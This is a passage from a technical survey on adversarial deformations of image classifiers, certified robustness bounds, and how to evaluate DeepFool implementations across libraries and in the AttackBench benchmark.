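Errors at different pixels can cancel, so the effect on a real network is smaller. Bounja and Sakat tested predictions of whether combined rotations and shifts would change an ImageNet classifier's decision, using 256 images and 16,384 transformed versions. A model that corrected for each parameter separately was wrong 11.97% of the time. Correcting for their joint effect reduced this to 10.23%. Measuring the classifier's response directly with small trial transformations reduced it further, to 10.00%, but took more computation. Bounja and Sakat did not test how much overshoot an attack needs.

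### Certified bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest deformation that changes the decision, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no deformation up to some size does.

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, provided the first certificates for general deforming vector fields. They compute the range of values each pixel can take if its sampling point moves by at most δ, then bound the network's scores over all images within those ranges. They can also require that neighbouring displacements differ by at most γ, which rules out rough fields. The next table gives the share of 100 test images certified by their more precise method, where δ limits each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacement:

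| δ, in pixels | MNIST, any field | MNIST, γ = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, any field | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 98% | 47% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 89% | 32% | 53% |

The MNIST network was trained against PGD, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained to be provably robust. The rise from 98% to 99% must come from the solver's five-minute limit, since any certificate for 0.4 pixels also holds for 0.3 pixels.

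The certificates do not extend to much larger displacements. On another MNIST network, Ruoss and colleagues certified only 13% of images against displacements of up to 0.9 pixels in any direction, though the uncertified images may still be robust. Running ADef on the same network would show how far apart the two bounds are.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many random deformations. Suppose the random rotations range up to λ in either direction, and the average output is p_A for the top class and p_B for the runner-up. Then no rotation smaller than λ(p_A − p_B) changes the averaged decision. With λ = 90 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same for any rotation smaller than 72 degrees.

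They certified 96.85% of MNIST images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 91.82% of CIFAR-10 and 39% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 10 degrees. They had trained the networks on the same kind of deformation. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, so attacking the underlying network does not test it.

For general vector fields, Alfarra and colleagues report certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of "2 pixels". This radius is the ℓ2 norm of all the displacements together, not the largest displacement. Shifting every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 2 pixels gives a norm of 2 × 28 = 56, so a radius of 2 covers a uniform shift of only 0.07 pixels. The half-pixel certificates from Ruoss and colleagues are much stronger for fields that move the whole image.

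According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing also has a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying an image that is not robust, and it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. Work on deterministic certificates has concentrated on speed. The Super-DeepG method in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) replaces a slow solver with formulas that run in parallel on a GPU.

### Whether training against pixel perturbations helps

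The early results conflict on whether training against pixel perturbations also protects networks against deformations. On MNIST, PGD training protected networks against ADef better than training on ADef's own examples did. In the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, however, an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept only 1.20% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.02% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 6.02% and the standard network 2.80%.

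The size of the deformations may explain much of the difference, since pixel training covers only small displacements. If a pixel is 14 pixels from the centre, a 30-degree rotation moves it about 7 pixels, far more than ADef's average field does.

Xiao and colleagues found that stAdv examples fooled adversarially trained networks 28% to 50% of the time, compared with at most 23% for two pixel attacks. From their description, they seem to have made the examples for undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. If so, attacking the defended networks directly would probably succeed more often. They also set a fixed limit on the size of the pixel attacks but only penalised roughness in stAdv.

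Training on the deformations themselves helped more with rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of 10 random transformations of each image. This raised accuracy under the grid-search attack from 2.80% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.42% to 52.76% on ImageNet. Adding a majority vote over random transformations of each test image brought the best results to 82% and 56%.

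More recent evidence also suggests that pixel training is not enough. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests standard verification benchmarks, including PGD-trained networks, against changes in camera angle and position. For changes of up to 5 degrees, the method certified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases under camera roll, but only 5% and 10% under pitch. It certified no traffic-sign cases for any of the six camera movements, although some of those failures may reflect the verifier's limits, since there were 178 timeouts. The results include no otherwise identical networks trained normally, so they do not show whether PGD training helped a little or not at all.

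## Checking that a reported result can be trusted

Programs named DeepFool that share the default η = 0.02 follow different rules, so the name and that value don't identify the attack. An evaluator should check the code first, then the returned images and the gradients, and finally how the report summarises the results.

### Differences between programs

*deepfool.py*, apparently a copy of the authors' Python code, departs from the DeepFool paper. The paper lengthens the total displacement once, after the loop. The code computes each new gradient at a point that already includes the overshoot, which amounts to lengthening every step. MindSpore's *DeepFool Attack* (2019), part of the MindArmour security library, also does this. CleverHans and ARES, another library for testing robustness, follow the paper. All four use η = 0.02 and stop after 50 iterations by default, but they differ in other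 ways:

| Program | Overshoot | Classes compared | Clipping to the pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *deepfool.py* | every step | the ten that score highest on the original image | none |
| MindSpore | every step | all | every step, if the user sets limits |
| CleverHans | once, after the loop | the ten that score highest on the current image | every step and after the overshoot |
| ARES | once, after the loop | all, but with an error | every step and after the overshoot |

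The error in ARES is that the code resets the smallest distance found so far to infinity before it examines each class. Each class therefore replaces the one before it as the nearest, and the attack moves towards the last class in the list instead of the one that is actually nearest. ARES also measures distance in ℓ∞ by default, while MindSpore uses ℓ2.

MindSpore's ℓ∞ version divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient twice. If that norm is 50, each step covers only about 2% of the remaining distance to the decision boundary, and on a linear classifier 36% of the original distance remains after 50 steps. If the norm is 0.5, the first step is about twice as long as necessary. When the user sets pixel limits, MindSpore also multiplies the displacement by the width of the range. This has no effect on images scaled from 0 to 1, but it makes the steps 255 times too long on a scale from 0 to 255.

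The Foolbox documentation lists the same defaults, an overshoot of 0.02 and a limit of 50 iterations, with ten candidate classes. The Torchattacks documentation gives the same two values but no setting for the number of classes. Neither explains where the attack applies the overshoot, so users have to read the source code. Torchattacks also writes the overshoot as a fraction (0.02) for DeepFool but as a multiplier (1.05) for FAB. Entering 0.05 for FAB would cut each step to about a twentieth of its proper length.

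### One η, two lengths

Suppose the margin along a line is −1 at t = 0. It rises with slope 1 until t = 0.5 and with slope 0.5 after that, so the boundary is at t = 1.5. Both kinds of program need two steps:

| | Overshoot at every step | Overshoot after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| End of first step | 1.02 | 1 |
| Margin there | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| End of second step | 1.510 | 1.500 |
| Returned length | 1.510 | 1.530 |
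| Excess | 0.6% | 2% |

The second program reaches the tie at 1.5. CleverHans gets past such ties by adding 0.00001 to the size of the margin before computing a step.

With η = 0.1, the returned lengths are 1.54 and 1.65, so two evaluators could use the same η on the same classifier and report distances 7% apart.

### Classify the returned images again

None of these four programs returns a list of which attacks succeeded. A program that reaches its iteration limit still returns its last image or perturbation. CleverHans and ARES also apply the overshoot and clip the image after their last test, so they never test the image they return. The SparseFool code in adversarial-attacks-pytorch tests each clipped image at the start of the next pass, so it never tests the image from the tenth and last pass.

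The evaluator should clip each perturbed image to the valid pixel range, apply any 8-bit rounding that the application requires, and classify the result. An image that keeps its original class counts as a failed attack, regardless of the perturbation length the program reports.

Clipping an adversarial image to the valid pixel range can move it back across the decision boundary. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.9, with x₁ and x₂ limited to [0, 1], and start at (0.95, 0.5), where f = −0.5. The linearised step moves the point to (1.15, 0.6), on the boundary. Clipping then moves it to (1, 0.6), where f = −0.3, on the original side. Because *deepfool.py* doesn't clip, it would count this attack as a success, and the failure would appear only when the evaluator clipped the image.

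Clipping inside the loop causes a slower failure. The first value is already at its limit, but each step still assigns it most of the change. Only the second value moves, so each iteration closes about 20% of the remaining gap. In exact arithmetic, CleverHans crosses the boundary at iteration 48, just before its iteration limit. MindSpore is still 0.000004 short after 50 iterations and fails. FAB's projection would reach the boundary in one step because it accounts for the limits on the values.

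Iteration counts help find such cases. DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations, so an evaluator should look closely at images that take dozens. Rerunning the failures with a limit of 200 iterations shows whether they only needed more.

### Check the gradients

A zero gradient has different effects in different programs. MindSpore adds a tiny constant to the gradient's norm, so the image doesn't change and the attack fails. In *deepfool.py*, if the gradients for all candidate classes are zero, the step becomes "not a number" (NaN), and the scores usually do too. NumPy's search for the largest score then returns class 0. The loop counts this as a success unless the original class was 0, so evaluators should count invalid values before computing a success rate.

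If the margin is −5 and the gradient norm is 0.001, the step has length 5,000. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, no perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can be longer than 55.4 in ℓ2. Clipping then pushes most pixel values to 0 or 1. The attack may succeed, but the reported distance is almost meaningless.

Evaluators can also compare the predicted and actual effects of a step. Before any overshoot, the linear approximation predicts that a step will raise the margin by |f|. In the two-step example, the first step raises it by 0.75 instead of 1, so the approximation is fairly good. If most steps barely raise the margin, or lower it, the gradients are misleading.

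#### A defence that misleads linearised attacks

Cinà and colleagues included a CIFAR-10 network with a gradient-obfuscation defence in *AttackBench*. Foolbox's version of DeepFool succeeded on every image, but its ℓ2 optimality score was only 0.9%. The original DeepFool code scored 1.2%, and two versions of FAB scored 1.2% and 1.4%. The single-step fast gradient method, combined with a search for the smallest successful perturbation, scored about 38%. APGD, which is projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, scored up to 95.8%.

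The gradients must therefore have carried some useful information about direction. A likely explanation is that their size was misleading. DeepFool and FAB divide the margin by the gradient's norm to decide how far to move, whereas nearly all the top-ranked attacks in *AttackBench* normalise or project the gradient, so its size doesn't set their step length. Cinà and colleagues didn't test this explanation on the defended network.

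### Compare more classes

Comparing too few classes usually lengthens the perturbations without lowering the success rate, so the problem is easy to miss. Ten candidates are only 1% of ImageNet's classes, though according to Foolbox's documentation a small number is usually sufficient and much faster. An evaluator can test whether the number is sufficient by attacking 100 images with all classes and checking if the median length falls.

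If almost all the adversarial images have the same label, the program may have an error like the one in ARES.

### Which failures a larger η can repair

| Failure | Effect of a larger η | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attack stops on the boundary or just short of it | usually repairs it | a small η and another iteration |
| The attack reaches its iteration limit while still approaching | may repair it, but adds length | a higher limit |
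| Clipping undoes the crossing | repairs it only if other pixels have room | a projection that respects the pixel range |
| The gradient is zero | none | a random restart or a gradient-free attack |
| The gradient is tiny | makes the perturbation even longer | an attack that sets its step length separately |
| The gradient points in the wrong direction | repairs it only by chance | a different attack |
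| The attack compares too few classes | lengthens the perturbation | more candidate classes |

In the clipping example, reaching the boundary by lengthening the first step and then clipping it would require η = 3. An evaluator who raises η and sees more successes should therefore check which failures became successes and how much longer the other perturbations became.

### Report failures as well as distances

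Suppose a classifier gets ten inputs right, and two attacks find these perturbation lengths:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | failed | failed |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Attack B is better, since it matches A on eight inputs and also succeeds on the other two, where A fails. But if the evaluator drops A's failures, A's perturbations have a median length of 0.55 and a mean of 0.625, compared with 0.70 and 1.05 for B. A's perturbations appear shorter only because A failed on the hardest inputs.

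Counting each failure as infinitely long gives both attacks a median of 0.70. Success rates at several limits show where they differ:

| Size limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |

Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong can also distort the results. If the test set also contained two such inputs and the evaluator counted them as successes with perturbations of length 0, A's success rate would rise from 80% to 83% and its median perturbation length would fall from 0.70 to 0.55.

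Programs differ in how they handle inputs that the model already misclassifies. ARES returns them unchanged. *deepfool.py* and CleverHans try to change the wrong prediction, possibly to the right one. MindSpore takes at least one step away from the label it receives, even if the prediction already differs from that label. Removing misclassified inputs before the attack avoids all three behaviours.

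A report should give the number of correctly classified inputs, the number of failures, the median perturbation size with failures included, and the success rate at several limits on perturbation size. It should name the norm, the program and its version, the value of the overshoot η and where the program applies it, the iteration limit, the number of classes and the pixel range.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

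Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the authors' own code. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set with five networks, and 5,000 ImageNet images with four networks. They kept each implementation's default settings except for a few changes, such as shorter runs for C&W.

*AttackBench* limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It counts the passes by wrapping the network, which avoids changing the attack's code. After the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients. It also records the best adversarial image found, since some programs return their last image even when an earlier one was closer to the original.

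Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search before they can report a minimal distance. *AttackBench* doubles or halves the size limit until it has one limit at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then bisects between them. The whole search has ten steps and counts towards the 2,000 passes.

#### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Let ε₀ be the largest of these best distances, ρ the accuracy before the attack, and A the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, from 0 to ε₀. If A* is the same area for the best distances, the attack's score on that network is

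(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The overall score is the average over the networks. A failure counts the same as a perturbation of length ε₀ or more.

Suppose the best distances for four correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. Then ε₀ is 1.0. The attack's distances fall short of ε₀ by 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, a total of 1.4, and the best distances fall short by a total of 1.8. The score is 1.4/1.8, or 78%.

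One very robust image can raise the score sharply. If the last image had a best distance of 10 and the attack found 12, the score would be 28.4/28.8, or 99%, even though the other three distances are unchanged. Small differences between high scores can therefore hide large relative errors on typical images, so an evaluator should also look at the medians.

The score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. Adding a stronger attack can reduce the best distances and lower the other attacks' scores.

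#### How the DeepFool versions did

The next table gives the success rate and optimality score of three DeepFool implementations for ℓ2 on the CIFAR-10 networks. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another attack library:

| Network | Authors' code | Foolbox | ART | Best score of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3%, 67.2% | 100%, 67.2% | 78.1%, 47.9% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 83.9%, 58.0% | 92.8%, 57.6% | 78.8%, 44.9% | 88.7% |
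| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 95.5%, 27.1% | 100%, 27.1% | 80.6%, 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 91.9%, 1.2% | 100%, 0.9% | 92.6%, 0.8% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 94.9%, 50.0% | 100%, 50.0% | 94.5%, 48.1% | 98.4% |
| Average | 92.5%, 40.7% | 98.6%, 40.6% | 84.9%, 32.3% | |

The original DeepFool code and Foolbox have almost the same optimality score, although Foolbox succeeds more often. ART is clearly worse on most networks. On the first three networks, it used 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes, the entire allowance, while the original code used about 4 to 7 forward and 24 to 51 backward passes. ART's low scores may therefore partly reflect how its code uses passes. Torchattacks' DeepFool crashed with an indexing error on some batches and has no results in this comparison.

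The success rates include images that the network already misclassified. On the network with the certified defence, two programs that never computed a gradient still had success rates of about 61%, so the network probably misclassified about that many images before any attack. If so, ART's 78.8% success rate means it changed about 46% of the correct decisions, compared with about 82% for Foolbox.

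Foolbox's DeepFool also did badly in ℓ∞, averaging 46.8%. The best ℓ∞ attack, targeted APGD, scored 97.6%. In ℓ2, DDN and APGD led with 92.9% each, followed by targeted APGD, PDGD and FMN.

Scores differ greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. One version of FAB averages 75% for ℓ2, but 94% without the obfuscated network, close to DDN's 95% on the remaining four networks. DeepFool averages only about 50% on those four, so obfuscation explains most of FAB's low score but not DeepFool's.

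#### Other differences between libraries

Other attacks' scores also depended on the implementation. APGD scored 90.9% for ℓ1 with its authors' code but about 26% in ART. ART runs five random starts instead of one, which leaves fewer passes for finding a small limit. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% for ℓ2 in one library and 36.2% with its authors' code. The two versions used different loss functions by default.

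Some rows in the benchmark look inconsistent. On the undefended network, Torchattacks' APGD had a success rate of 5.2% after one forward pass and no backward passes, but an ℓ2 optimality score of 66.2%. If the attack never changed an image, its optimality score should be zero. The success rate and the score may come from different sets of images, one returned by the program and the other recorded by the wrapper. Evaluators should check such entries before rejecting a library because of them.

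### When a fast attack is enough

DeepFool is enough to show that a classifier is not robust. If it finds a valid perturbation of length 0.1 and the classifier still misclassifies the returned image, the boundary is at most 0.1 away, whatever a stronger attack finds. A large distance is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack might find a shorter perturbation.

DeepFool is also useful for quick checks during training and, like SuperDeepFool, for removing easy cases. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version took 21 seconds, compared with 262 for DDN. SuperDeepFool with a line search is a better fast attack when the length of the perturbation matters, but *AttackBench* didn't test it.

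To compare networks with different training or defences, an evaluator should use several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. DDN and targeted APGD are reasonable choices for ℓ2. If the gradients may be misleading, the evaluator should add a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, a random search available in Torchattacks. *AttackBench* covers only gradient-based attacks, so even its best distances on the obfuscated network could be too large.

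Another option is the newer ℓ2 set from Scionis and colleagues, which combines ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin. The results in *AttackBench* show why an evaluator needs more than one attack. ALMA scored at least 98% on two CIFAR-10 networks but only 37.6% on the obfuscated one.

If running several attacks on every image would take too long, an evaluator can run them on a random sample of a few hundred images for each network. If DeepFool's excess differs widely between the networks, as it did between those with and without max-pooling, comparing them requires running the stronger attacks on all images.
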